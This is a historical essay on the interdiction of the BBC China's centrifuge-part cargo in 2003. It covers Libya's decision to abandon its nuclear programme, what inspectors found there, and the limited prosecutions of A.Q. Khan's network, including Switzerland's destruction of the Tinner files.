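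An earlier seizure on land would also have been difficult. SCOPE's parts were legal in Malaysia, and the CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police about them until 10 November, five weeks after Taranto. In Dubai the parts were still aluminium goods from an engineering firm, with no declared connection to Libya. Once they were aboard the BBC China and bound for Libya, an innocent explanation was much harder to maintain.

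### Counting the cargo

The parts were in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police published a list of "several items" from the five containers, so the inventory below is probably incomplete. The last column compares each count with Libya's order for 10,000 L-2 centrifuges.

| Part | Pieces seized | Pieces per 100 centrifuges ordered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Casing | 2,208 | 22 |
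| Molecular pump | 2,208 | 22 |
| Top spacer | 608 | 6 |
| Positioner | 10,549 | 105 |
| Top end | 1,680 | 17 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 | 22 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 | 11 |
| Clamp holder | 400 | 4 |
| Flange | 4,525 | 45 |
| **Total** | **25,442** | **254** |

At one casing per machine, the 2,208 casings would have been enough for about a fifth of the order. The matching numbers of casings, pumps and crash rings suggest that SCOPE worked in batches. The numbers of the other parts vary too much for the containers to have held complete sets of even the nine parts listed, so Libya would have had to combine these parts with earlier or later deliveries.

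The listed cargo was roughly 2.5 per cent of the full order of about a million parts. SCOPE's share of the order was up to about 15 per cent, or 150,000 parts, and the seizure took about a sixth of that. None of the seized parts were for the rotor, the spinning assembly, which Libya also lacked.

Press reports were often much less precise. The Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) reported that the ship carried "thousands of centrifuges", but it is not known to have carried even one complete machine. A photo caption in Salisbury's article also calls the cargo "gas centrifuges", although his text correctly describes components. American officials spoke in December 2003 of "thousands of parts", which was accurate but vague.

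Their valuation of the cargo at tens of millions of dollars is harder to accept. SCOPE's entire contract, covering all its shipments, was worth about $3.4 million. Libya paid the network far more than the parts cost to make, but even that markup does not explain the valuation. If the whole programme cost Libya between $100 million and $200 million, the two figures in Tenet's story, 2.5 per cent of the parts would account for at most $5 million. This estimate is crude, since parts differ in value and the price also covered other goods. But SCOPE's aluminium pieces were among the easier parts to make, so they were probably worth less than average.

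Libya therefore lost little equipment in the seizure, and the order was stalled anyway for lack of rotors. Salisbury argues that the parts gave the American and British governments tangible proof of the network's activities, which they could show to others without exposing some of their sources. How much this influenced Gaddafi is disputed.

### What got through

Salisbury identifies the cargo taken at Taranto as the fourth shipment from the factory. The first three probably reached Libya. SCOPE's deliveries to Dubai began in December 2002, the same month L-2 parts started to arrive in Libya in large quantities. IAEA inspectors examined the L-2 components there in January 2004 and found them in unopened boxes.

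Tahir said that two Turkish consignments also escaped seizure. The "aluminum casting and dynamo" that Jireh had supplied for the Libyan workshop travelled on the BBC China with SCOPE's parts, but nobody stopped them. Two weeks after the seizure, Tahir arranged to ship electrical cabinets and voltage regulators through Dubai to Libya on behalf of Selim Alguadis, another Turkish supplier, and he said these arrived unobstructed. The Malaysian police found both deliveries odd enough to recommend scepticism about the whole action against the ship.

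The authorities who seized the BBC China missed a container of L-2 components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to a footnote in the IAEA's May 2004 report. Libya reported the container to the agency, and it later left the country with the rest of the centrifuge equipment.

The container probably came from Turkey. An atomic expert said so in a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder, and diplomats quoted by AFP in Dawn also described Turkey as a source of Libya's centrifuge parts. The Mail & Guardian wrote that the container came from Malaysia, perhaps assuming it had the same origin as the seized cargo.

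The sixth container's route is less certain. IAEA officials said that it had been aboard the BBC China with the other five, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*. But the ship was less than two days from Libya in early October, and the container arrived five months later. It may have waited at another port or travelled on a later voyage, but none of these accounts explains the delay.

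The March container could have been Jireh's consignment, which was also Turkish and on the same ship. "Dynamo" may be a loose word for the centrifuge motors that Turkish workshops made for the network. Alguadis's electrical equipment is a less likely match, because Tahir said it had already reached Libya in a statement that the Malaysian police published on 20 February 2004, before the container landed. If Tahir was right about both consignments, at least two deliveries got past the authorities, and the IAEA's footnote covers only one of them.

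The American officials who described the seizure in December 2003 did not mention any missed cargo. By June 2004 they also had to explain some missing parts, which Libya had told the IAEA it ordered but never received. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that either Khan's suppliers had cheated the Libyans, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

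The authorities may have missed the Turkish goods because they were working from a list of container numbers and were likely to leave on board anything their informants had not reported. Urs Tinner would have known much more about SCOPE's output than about what Turkish workshops were sending. The Malaysian police seemed to suspect that the authorities had let the Turkish goods pass on purpose, but they offered no evidence beyond Tahir's account.

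### Why experts could not identify the parts

The Malaysian nuclear specialists who failed to identify the seized parts were working from photographs of loose pieces. Their licensing board said it could not tell definitely what the parts were for without knowing at least "a significant portion" of the assembly they came from. Flanges, spacers and clamp holders are ordinary engineering parts, and the police noted that similar components are used in petrochemical and water treatment equipment. Urs had removed SCOPE's drawings, which might have shown how the pieces fitted together.

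The IAEA inspector who recognised Urenco's design at Natanz earlier that year had a much easier task than Malaysia's specialists, because he was looking at assembled machines and had worked at Urenco. Malaysia had no enrichment programme in which they could have gained that experience.

The police had reason to stress how innocent the parts looked, because they were defending a Malaysian company and their country's controls. Some of their reassurances are doubtful. They said that no factory in Malaysia could make a complete centrifuge and that SCOPE lacked the skill to make rotating parts. But the Institute for Science and International Security reported, in findings summarised by Dawn, that a company near SCOPE had made aluminium rotors for Libya's L-1 machines. The licensing board's technical point is still sound, because it is hard to tell much about a machine from a loose flange made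 for it.

The order offered better clues than the parts did. A factory with 30 staff was making thousands of components, supposedly for the oil industry, and sending them to a trading company, while the factory's foreign consultant erased the drawings. An official who knew this might have asked who the final customer was. But Malaysian law did not control such components, so the official would have had little power to hold them even if the answer was troubling.

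Without the container numbers, a customs officer at Taranto would have had no particular reason to choose those five containers from everything else on the ship. If he had opened one, he would have found aluminium parts and a Malaysian firm's logo, and he could have held the parts as undeclared cargo.

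## Libya's renunciation, December 2003

Within four days of the seizure at Taranto, a British intelligence officer told Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, what the BBC China had been carrying. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. By then American and British officials had been talking to Libya in secret, with interruptions, for more than four years. How much the seizure contributed to Libya's decision depends on what Libya had already conceded in those talks.

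### The talks of 1999 and 2000

Libya's main dispute with the West was over terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people, and the United States and Britain later charged two Libyan agents. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992, adding to those the United States had imposed in the 1980s. In August 1998 Washington and London separated Lockerbie from the weapons dispute. Libya could get the UN sanctions suspended by handing over the suspects, but the American sanctions would stay until it dealt with its weapons programmes. It handed over the two men in April 1999.

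Secret talks began a month later. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* (2006) cites the American negotiator Martin Indyk, who later wrote that Libya offered at the first session to end its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections under it. The Clinton administration put Lockerbie first, because the victims' families insisted on it and intelligence reports described no imminent threat from Libya's weapons. It suspended the talks in 2000 because it feared a leak during the presidential election.

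Libya's offer is hard to take at face value because Libya went on to take delivery of the L-2 samples and the UF6 and to place its large centrifuge order. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a recent book chapter on how threats and assurances work together, draws on the scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's interviews with Libyan officials to argue that Gaddafi was exploring a settlement while building weapons in case he did not get one. If that is right, the United States probably missed a good opportunity in 1999, when Libya had only Pakistan's surplus L-1 machines and no weapon documents.

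The Bush administration resumed the talks in October 2001. Its negotiator, William Burns, told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in overthrowing Gaddafi. He found them reluctant to discuss nuclear matters and nervous about hidden agendas. In the autumn of 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to Gaddafi to propose negotiations on his weapons.

### The negotiations of 2003

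The reply came early in 2003, when Kusa and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told MI6 that Libya wanted to "clear the air". An MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began, according to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017). Tobey, who had worked on President Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former officials who had dealt with Libya. A few days after the flight, Bush and Blair agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services.

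Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met the Libyans in April, May and August but made little progress. Libya wanted a sign of good faith before it acted, while Bush would concede nothing until outsiders could verify that the weapons were gone. In early September Gaddafi met the two men in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He angrily denied having such weapons and objected to inspections, but said "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

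Both sides kept the talks very quiet. Before the April meeting in a Geneva hotel, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room where Kappes and his British colleague were waiting, and the colleague hurried off to send the Libyans to another floor. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, did not learn of the talks until September, and John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official and a champion of the PSI, learned of the agreement only around the time it was announced.

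Bolton knew about the seizure and planned a press conference to celebrate it. Tenet, the CIA director, stopped him because Bush and Blair had decided to confront the Libyans in private. Allen confronted them on 7 October. The Libyans replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That could be partly true, since the order was at least two years old, but nobody in Tripoli had cancelled it.

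Libya then let in a team of American and British experts from 19 to 29 October. Libyan officials disclosed a good deal about missiles and chemical weapons but maintained that the nuclear programme was for electricity. Tobey reports that some of the officials seemed to suspect Gaddafi of testing their loyalty.

On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a February 2002 recording of Khan discussing the centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear programme. According to the Libyan transcript of this meeting, which British journalists found after 2011, Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about such information at the UN. He then passed on a message from Bush expressing a personal desire for friendship. When the experts returned for a visit from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons, showed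 the team the UF6, and handed over the weapon documents.

The Libyans still resisted saying so in public. At a six-hour meeting in London on 16 December, they brought a draft statement that did not mention any banned weapons. American troops had captured Saddam Hussein three days earlier, and Gaddafi now wanted to postpone the announcement. Blair telephoned him on 18 December, according to Tobey. Gaddafi said he did not want to seem to have given in to Washington, and he feared an American attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised that both governments would respond positively to a clear statement. Libya's foreign minister made the statement the next day, and Gaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

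### What the inspectors found

On the night of 25 January 2004 an American military transport aircraft landed outside Tripoli with its insignia painted over at Libya's request. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes how Americans, Britons and Libyans loaded 17 pallets in about five hours. The cargo weighed 25 tonnes and included the UF6, missile guidance sets, documents and some advanced centrifuge rotors. The rotors probably came from the two sample L-2 machines, since the large order never produced any. In March a ship took away another 1,000 tons, including missiles, bulkier centrifuge parts and a plant for converting uranium ore into other compounds.

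The fullest inventories come from the IAEA and from Salama, in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?*.

| Item | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and components for 200 more | A working plant, even on a pilot scale |
| L-2 centrifuges | Two samples, about 4,000 casings and many other parts | Rotating parts for the machines it had ordered |
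| UF6 | About 2 tonnes from the network | Any means of making more |
| Uranium ore concentrate | 2,263 tonnes, bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981 | A working plant to convert it |
| Weapon documents | Design and manufacturing papers, received in late 2001 or early 2002 | The capability to make the components |

Libyan technicians had begun to arrange the L-1 machines in three cascades of 9, 19 and 64. The IAEA reports that none was complete when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002, though Salama lists the smallest as complete. Libya said it had never run any of them with uranium, and the agency found no evidence against this. The 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Salama also lists was in fresh reactor fuel, and Libya had not enriched it.

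Libya was therefore years from a bomb. It first needed thousands of rotors and more UF6. By Salama's estimate, it had less than a third of the UF6 required for one weapon. Even with enough enriched uranium, it would still have had to build the weapon. Libya said it had done no work with the weapon documents, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The agency also judged the country's industry unsuited to making the components.

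American intelligence had estimated that Libya might be able to build a warhead by 2007, but later concluded that it had overestimated Libya's abilities. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that assembling the enrichment plant would take four or five years. That alone would put the earliest date for a warhead at about 2008, assuming someone solved the problem of the rotors.

American officials made the programme sound more advanced when they displayed the equipment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in March 2004 and spoke of more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright replied that these were only casings and that he doubted more than two had rotors. He still considered the Libyan programme very serious.

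### How the disclosures exposed the suppliers

The IAEA's board welcomed Libya's openness but noted in a resolution circulated by the United Nations (2004) that the country had breached its safeguards obligations over an extended period. Inspectors then spent more than four years checking Libya's account. For example, they counted 6,367 drums of uranium ore concentrate, the number Libya had declared.

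Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments to the network, which the agency could compare with shipping papers, the equipment now in the United States, and interviews with members of the network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) reports that within eight months the agency's experts had found features in Libya's centrifuge drawings that matched parts they had seen in Iran. They had also established that the network obtained L-2 bases, motors, power converters and magnets from foreign suppliers, and had found L-1 rotor cylinders in one supplier's shipments.

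The evidence also helped inspectors check Libya's account. Some of Libya's equipment carried traces of enriched uranium, which could have meant that Libya had secretly enriched uranium itself. Libya said the traces had arrived with the equipment. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge components for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation.

Some of the IAEA's inquiries were inconclusive. The agency established how the UF6 had travelled to Libya but not where it came from. Libya named the company that had sold it other uranium compounds in 2002, but the labels on the containers were false. The agency also traced engineers who had designed nuclear facilities for Libya in 1986, but their employer had told them only that the work was secret and the site would be hot and dry.

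Libya also left things out, including its early meetings with Khan. In *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, Crail points out that these omissions did not suggest any attempt to keep a weapons capability. In September 2008 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said inspections in Libya could now be routine.

Libya was less honest about chemical weapons. After Gaddafi's fall, the interim government found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. Nobody has reported a comparable nuclear find. One reason may be that the network's records and informants gave inspectors an independent check on what Libya had bought.

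### Why Gaddafi gave up

During the 2004 election campaign, Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the war in Iraq for Libya's decision. Cheney often said that Gaddafi had come forward five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had already revealed its most secret work by the time the experts' second visit ended on 12 December. Saddam's capture the next day made Gaddafi hesitate.

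The invasion is a more plausible cause than the capture. Libya approached MI6 as American forces were gathering around Iraq, and Salama repeats a report that Gaddafi told the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. But the remark is second-hand, and Libya was less submissive after the invasion than it suggests. Libya refused verification throughout the summer, and the Malaysian factory was still sending parts to Dubai in August.

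Threats had produced the same mixed result before. After the attacks of September 2001, according to Libya's foreign minister, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi did not get rid of them. Libya offered help against terrorism but kept buying centrifuges. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, Gaddafi expected the Americans to use any admission as their case for war, as they had used Iraq's supposed weapons, so fear gave him a reason to deny everything as well as a reason to settle.

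Sanctions may have given Libya an earlier motive. By 2003 it was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. Its oilfields depended on American equipment that it could no longer buy, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were reconditioning parts from junkyards. Jentleson and Whytock describe a long quarrel in the regime between officials who wanted foreign investment and others who wanted to keep defying the West. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with the officials who wanted investment.

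Economic need cannot fully explain the decision. Libya's economy was at its worst in the early and mid-1990s, with inflation as high as 50 per cent in 1994, yet Gaddafi chose to revive the nuclear programme in 1995. Oil revenue then roughly doubled between 1998 and the early 2000s, so the pressure was easing when he agreed to give the programme up. The UN sanctions were also no longer in force, but the American ones remained, and Wyn Bowen, a historian of Libya's programme quoted in *They Will Laugh at Us*, stresses that only Washington could lift them and readmit Libya to normal relations. Sanctions therefore explain why Gaddafi wanted an agreement with the United States, but do little to explain why he made one in December 2003.

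Jentleson and Whytock give more weight to diplomacy. In their view, coercion works when the demands are limited, the threats are credible and each concession brings a reward. They argue that American policy failed in the 1980s because it aimed to remove Gaddafi, who could gain nothing by complying, and succeeded once it aimed only to change his policies. The Libyans repeatedly asked for reassurance that the aim was not to remove him, first over the Lockerbie trial and again in the final days before the announcement.

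*They Will Laugh at Us* goes further and treats the lack of assurance as the main obstacle from 1998 on. Its best evidence is that Libya's concessions followed gestures of good faith. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that Britain and the United States were not looking for a pretext to attack.

This argument fits the last three months of 2003 better than any other, but it has two weaknesses. First, Saif had reason to present his father's retreat as an agreement between friends. Second, each gesture came with new evidence against Libya, so it is hard to tell whether the gestures or the evidence moved Gaddafi. Bush's message, for example, arrived at the same meeting as the recording of Khan.

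Bolton made the strongest claim for the seizure, saying in September 2004 that it had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision, as Boese reports. He was a poor witness because his colleagues had kept him out of the negotiations and he wanted to show that the PSI worked. Officials who knew more disagreed about the PSI's part in the seizure. Tenet wrote that the PSI had almost nothing to do with catching the ship, while Kappes said it made it possible to bring the ship into harbour. Tobey takes a sensible middle view, that the governments would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway but found it easier because Germany and Italy had both joined the PSI.

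The sequence of events partly supports Bolton. Libya had refused verification for six months but admitted the first experts 12 days after Allen's visit. An American presidential commission on intelligence called the seizure a critical factor. But the seizure cannot explain why Libya opened the talks in March, and it did not produce a full confession. Libyan officials were still hiding most of the nuclear programme in late October and gave it up only after hearing the recording.

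The explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because they account for different parts of the decision. Economic need and the offer of normal relations gave Gaddafi a lasting reason to settle. The American threat probably made him hurry. The seizure and the recording then made it pointless to keep the centrifuges out of the deal. Because the two governments used this evidence privately, it was less dangerous for him to confess.

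### What would have happened without the seizure

Libya would probably have admitted foreign experts eventually, since Gaddafi had in early September accepted the idea of visits. The CIA and MI6 could also have shown him other evidence they already had, such as the recording of Khan and the Tinner family's files, which they had copied in June.

The shipment was nonetheless harder to dismiss than the recording. Kusa might have dismissed a conversation from February 2002 as an old plan that Libya had since dropped, but he could not say that about parts that were on their way to Libya in October 2003, while his government was negotiating. Using the recording alone would also have revealed that Western intelligence had bugged Khan, but not how much it knew about the deliveries.

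A settlement on the same terms some months later therefore seems most likely. The main danger was a partial settlement, in which Libya gave up its chemical weapons and missiles but kept its centrifuges hidden. Libyan officials tried roughly this in October, even after they knew about the seizure. Delay would also have been risky, because a leak could have ended the talks, and the growing insurgency in Iraq was making the threat of another American invasion less believable.

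### How 2011 changed the lesson

Bush and Blair wanted other governments to see that disarmament would be rewarded. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006, and Libya won a seat on the Security Council in 2007. Gaddafi did not get the non-aggression pact he had asked for during the negotiations, but in June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a joint letter promising not to threaten or use force against each other's territory or political independence.

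In March 2011 Britain, France and the United States began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which were closing in on rebels. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, memoirs by President Obama and his advisers suggest that the 2003 agreement played almost no part in the American decision to intervene. None of the senior officials appears to have raised it. Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that countries like Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, and the discussion moved on.

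The American and British governments could argue that they had never promised to protect Gaddafi while he attacked his own people. The Security Council had also authorised force to protect civilians. But the British letter contained no exception for a civil war, and in 2003 Gaddafi had sought an assurance that giving up his weapons would not lead to his overthrow.

North Korea drew that conclusion at once. On 22 March 2011 its foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya and had then attacked it. North Korea repeated the argument after its nuclear test of January 2016. In April 2018 Bolton, by then President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea's disarmament. Kim Kye Gwan, a North Korean vice foreign minister, rejected the comparison and threatened to reconsider the planned summit with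 Trump. Trump rejected the model too, but also suggested that North Korea might meet Gaddafi's fate if it refused a deal. The quarrel helped lead Trump to cancel the summit briefly, before it took place that June.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, made a similar point in March 2011. He mocked Gaddafi for packing his nuclear equipment onto a ship and handing it to the West, and contrasted this with Iran's refusal to back down. In April 2025, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that an agreement with Iran would be acceptable only if it followed the Libyan example, with the Americans supervising the destruction of Iran's facilities. Iran refused to give up enrichment in the talks that followed.

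These statements are weaker evidence of motive than they seem, because both governments had reasons to keep their programmes long before 2011. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. Jentleson and Whytock reported about five years before the intervention that North Korea was demanding a promise of non-aggression and that Iran's negotiators kept asking for American security assurances. Iran also signed an agreement in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, but it limited Iran's enrichment and let it keep thousands of centrifuges. Libya, in contrast, had shipped everything out within months and had to trust the other side afterwards.

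It is also doubtful that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. On the most favourable estimate, Libya might have finished its enrichment plant by 2008 and had a weapon by 2011. More probably it would have had an unfinished plant, which the United States or Israel might have bombed. For a government deciding whether to disarm, however, that uncertainty matters less than the fact that Gaddafi gave up his programme and foreign air forces later helped overthrow him.

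## What happened to Khan and his associates

Libya's disclosures gave investigators names, invoices and centrifuge parts from about a dozen countries, but few convictions followed. Khan confessed and received a pardon. Urs Tinner, who had been a CIA informant, spent the longest known time in custody, about four years and two months.

### Khan's confession and pardon

President Musharraf first tried to deal with Khan quietly. When Khan's contract as head of his laboratory expired in March 2001, Musharraf made him a presidential adviser instead of renewing it. In September 2003, Tenet confronted Musharraf in a New York hotel room with details of Khan's dealings, as Corera told the Carnegie Council. Musharraf took no public action for four months. But by January 2004, IAEA inspectors had seen the network's centrifuges in Libya, and Pakistan could no longer treat the matter as a private American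 complaint.

At the end of January Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf. Khan confessed on live television on 4 February, and Musharraf pardoned him at once. Pakistan had forced the confession under international pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Khan's friends negotiated the terms, which confined him to his house in Islamabad but guaranteed that Pakistan would not hand him over to anyone. Corera thinks Khan could bargain because he had smuggled information abroad about what other Pakistanis knew. Khan was also extremely popular. When he left the house for cancer surgery in 2006, members of parliament called for his release.

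Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or the United States question Khan directly. They had to give their questions to Pakistan's intelligence agency, which put them to Khan and relayed his answers. The agency may have known about the sales, and it could edit both the questions and the answers. Pakistan declared its own investigation finished in 2006.

Khan withdrew his confession in May 2008. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* cites interviews in which Khan said that he had not confessed voluntarily and that Western suppliers were behind the trade. He said that files Switzerland had just destroyed would have done much to clear him, which nobody could now check. He also said that he had only followed the Pakistani government's orders. Albright and Rietz dismiss this defence as an attempt to repair his reputation, and it is hard to reconcile with his claim that Western suppliers were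 responsible.

In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court ended Khan's house arrest, but the authorities continued to control his movements. In *The Long Shadow of A.Q. Khan*, Collins (2018) describes him as a guest of honour at official ceremonies, whom admirers again called the saviour of Pakistan. He died in 2021 without having faced trial in Pakistan.

### What the Pakistani state knew

The evidence of official involvement is strongest for North Korea. Khan wanted North Korean missiles partly because the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, his rival for money and prestige, was developing a missile with Chinese help. Corera suggests that officials may have told Khan to do whatever it took to get a missile, without ordering him to trade centrifuges for it. Albright and Rietz conclude that he went further than the government had authorised. In both accounts, officials had approved some kind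 of exchange.

Libya paid cash, and the Pakistani state gained nothing obvious from the deal. Both accounts treat it as Khan's own business. But in his statement to the Inspector General of Police, Tahir said that UF6 was flown from Pakistan to Libya around 2001, and centrifuges in 2001 or 2002. If he was right, Khan probably no longer ran the laboratory by then and needed help from people who still worked there. Tahir's dates may be imprecise, since the IAEA places the known deliveries of complete centrifuges in 1997 and 2000. Even if the shipments were that early, somebody had to let the cargo out of a guarded laboratory and through an airport. That suggests individual officers helped or were negligent, but it is far from showing that the government decided to sell.

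The two containers of used centrifuges that went to Iran in 1994 or 1995 raise the same difficulty. Khan then ran the laboratory and could have released its discarded machines himself. Albright and Rietz believe that he also acted without government authority in his dealings with Iran.

Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001. This suggests that he had suspicions about Khan and preferred not to pursue them, though some people suspect that he approved the sales. The 2004 settlement suited both governments because it let Pakistan blame one man and let the United States keep an ally it needed against al-Qaeda.

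### The record of prosecutions

Albright and Rietz estimate that more than 50 key people worked in the network. The table lists the best documented cases. Its figures for the Tinners come from the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012*).

| Person | Role | Charge | Outcome | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan, Pakistan | Supplied the designs and led the sales | None | Pardon | Five years of house arrest |
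| B.S.A. Tahir, Malaysia | Chief organiser | None | Detention without trial | About 4 years |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Arranged the South African work | Supporting Libya's centrifuge plant | 5½ years | 2 years |
| Gerhard Wisser, South Africa | Found the manufacturer | Nuclear trafficking | Plea bargain; long sentence, mostly not enforced | Mostly house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges, South Africa | Refined the drawings and helped supervise the work | Nuclear trafficking | Plea bargain; long sentence, mostly not enforced | Mostly house arrest |
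| Johan Meyer, South Africa | Built the equipment | Nuclear trafficking | Charges dropped in return for evidence | No sentence |
| Urs Tinner, Switzerland | Trained technicians and oversaw production | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 50 months | 50 months, before trial |
| Marco Tinner, Switzerland | Ran the family's companies | The same, and forgery | 41 months and a fine | 41 months, before trial |
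| Friedrich Tinner, Switzerland | Supplied equipment and contacts | Promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons | 24 months suspended and a fine | 5 months, before trial |
| Henk Slebos, Netherlands | Supplied Khan's Pakistani programme | Illegal exports | Short prison sentence | Probably 4 months |
| Peter and Paul Griffin | Alleged suppliers through a Dubai company | None | Never tried | None |
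| SCOPE's managers, Malaysia | Ran the factory that made the aluminium parts | None | Cleared by police | None |

Albright and Rietz give Marco's sentence as 2.4 years, but the 41 months in the judgment match the dates of his detention. The figure for Slebos is less certain. Butler, Salama and Spector (2006) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists only that he "got off with a reduced sentence", while American RadioWorks mentions an unnamed Dutch supplier who spent four months in prison in 2006. The Griffins told the Los Angeles Times that they had no dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

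In Malaysia, Tahir was still free when the police published his statement in February 2004. The foreign minister refused to say what would happen to him, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004). The government later detained him under an internal security law that required no trial. The police had found no offence to charge, because Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover the parts.

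The police also cleared SCOPE's managers, saying Tahir and Urs had misled them. That may be true, but no court tested it, and the investigation had a conflict of interest. The prime minister's son and two other investors controlled SCOPE's parent group, and the police had briefed the prime minister three days after the CIA and MI6 first approached them. He ordered a detailed and transparent inquiry. In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on Khan, Tahir and others, including the parent group's chief executive. It lifted the chief executive's sanctions in 2011, after he had fought to clear his name.

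### The plant near Johannesburg

On 1 September 2004 South African police raided Tradefin, an engineering company in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg. They found 11 forty-foot containers holding a two-storey system of steel pipes, pumps and valves, built to feed uranium hexafluoride into Libya's centrifuges and collect the enriched gas. The system weighed 200 tons, and the head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office valued it at about $33 million.

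The work had begun with a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer living in South Africa, whether his firm could make "certain pipe work systems" for a client he did not name. Lerch, an old friend of Wisser's, was also there. Wisser told the police that he was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the $1 million commission. Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery, and Wisser recalled, "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that." He took the job to Johan Meyer, Tradefin's owner, who had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. Wisser's employee Daniel Geiges helped Meyer interpret poor drawings from Pakistan.

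Meyer admitted that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he did not know which country had ordered it. Tahir refused to meet Meyer. In May 2003 two men who said they were Egyptian spent a week testing the finished system, and they would not name the customer either. According to Wisser, Meyer's next payment came from Libya, which alarmed him. Tradefin then photographed the system, took it apart and packed it in the order the buyer would need to reassemble it.

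The equipment was ready to leave when the authorities seized the BBC China's cargo that October. According to the Bundesstrafgericht, Tahir later said the network had considered flying the equipment to Libya but dropped the idea after the seizure. The containers stayed in a corner of Meyer's factory for almost another year. The Malaysian police report of February 2004 may have helped to keep them hidden, since it included Tahir's statement that Lerch had tried and failed to buy pipes in South Africa.

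In December 2003, American officials had asked South Africa to look into Tradefin after finding a lathe in Libya that had passed through the company's factory. At first the police found only records of the lathe. Their questions frightened Wisser, who urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings in "an Easter bonfire". Meyer refused, and his lawyer said he regarded the system as a work of art. The police later found five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs, and a videotape showing the inside of Khan's laboratory.

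The Los Angeles Times reported that the system was for 1,000 centrifuges. A Urenco expert who studied the South African papers for German prosecutors concluded that the plant was to have 5,832, and a diagram on Marco Tinner's computer showed the same number. Both figures could be right if the containers held only the first part of a larger plant.

Meyer gave evidence against Wisser and Geiges in return for having his own charges dismissed. Wisser and Geiges said they had thought the equipment was for a water purification plant. A magistrate said this lacked "the ring of truth", given Wisser's experience in the nuclear industry. The two agreed to plead guilty before their story was tested at trial. The court imposed terms of up to 18 years but required only five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly under house arrest.

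Lerch's case took longer. Swiss police arrested him in November 2004 on a German warrant for allegedly receiving $4.25 million for helping Libya. His first trial in Germany collapsed after the judge accused the prosecutors of misconduct. In October 2008 a court in Stuttgart convicted him in a shortened procedure. He served two years, half of that time in Switzerland while he waited for extradition.

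### Switzerland destroys its own evidence

German police arrested Urs Tinner on 8 October 2004, and five days later Swiss prosecutors opened a formal investigation of him and Marco. The prosecutors searched the homes and offices of the family and its associates, and sent 22 requests for legal help to 17 countries. American officials had already vouched for the Tinners in private, and as evidence against the family grew, one senior official after another pressed Switzerland to treat the Tinners leniently.

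The Americans also wanted protection for the CIA agents who had operated in Switzerland, and control of the files the police had seized. Christoph Blocher, the Swiss justice minister, discussed the case in Washington in 2007. According to Swissinfo, he later said the Americans had asked for thousands of files and he had refused to hand them over. On 29 August 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, denied prosecutors permission to pursue the espionage side of the case. On 14 November it secretly ordered the police to destroy everything they had seized from the family.

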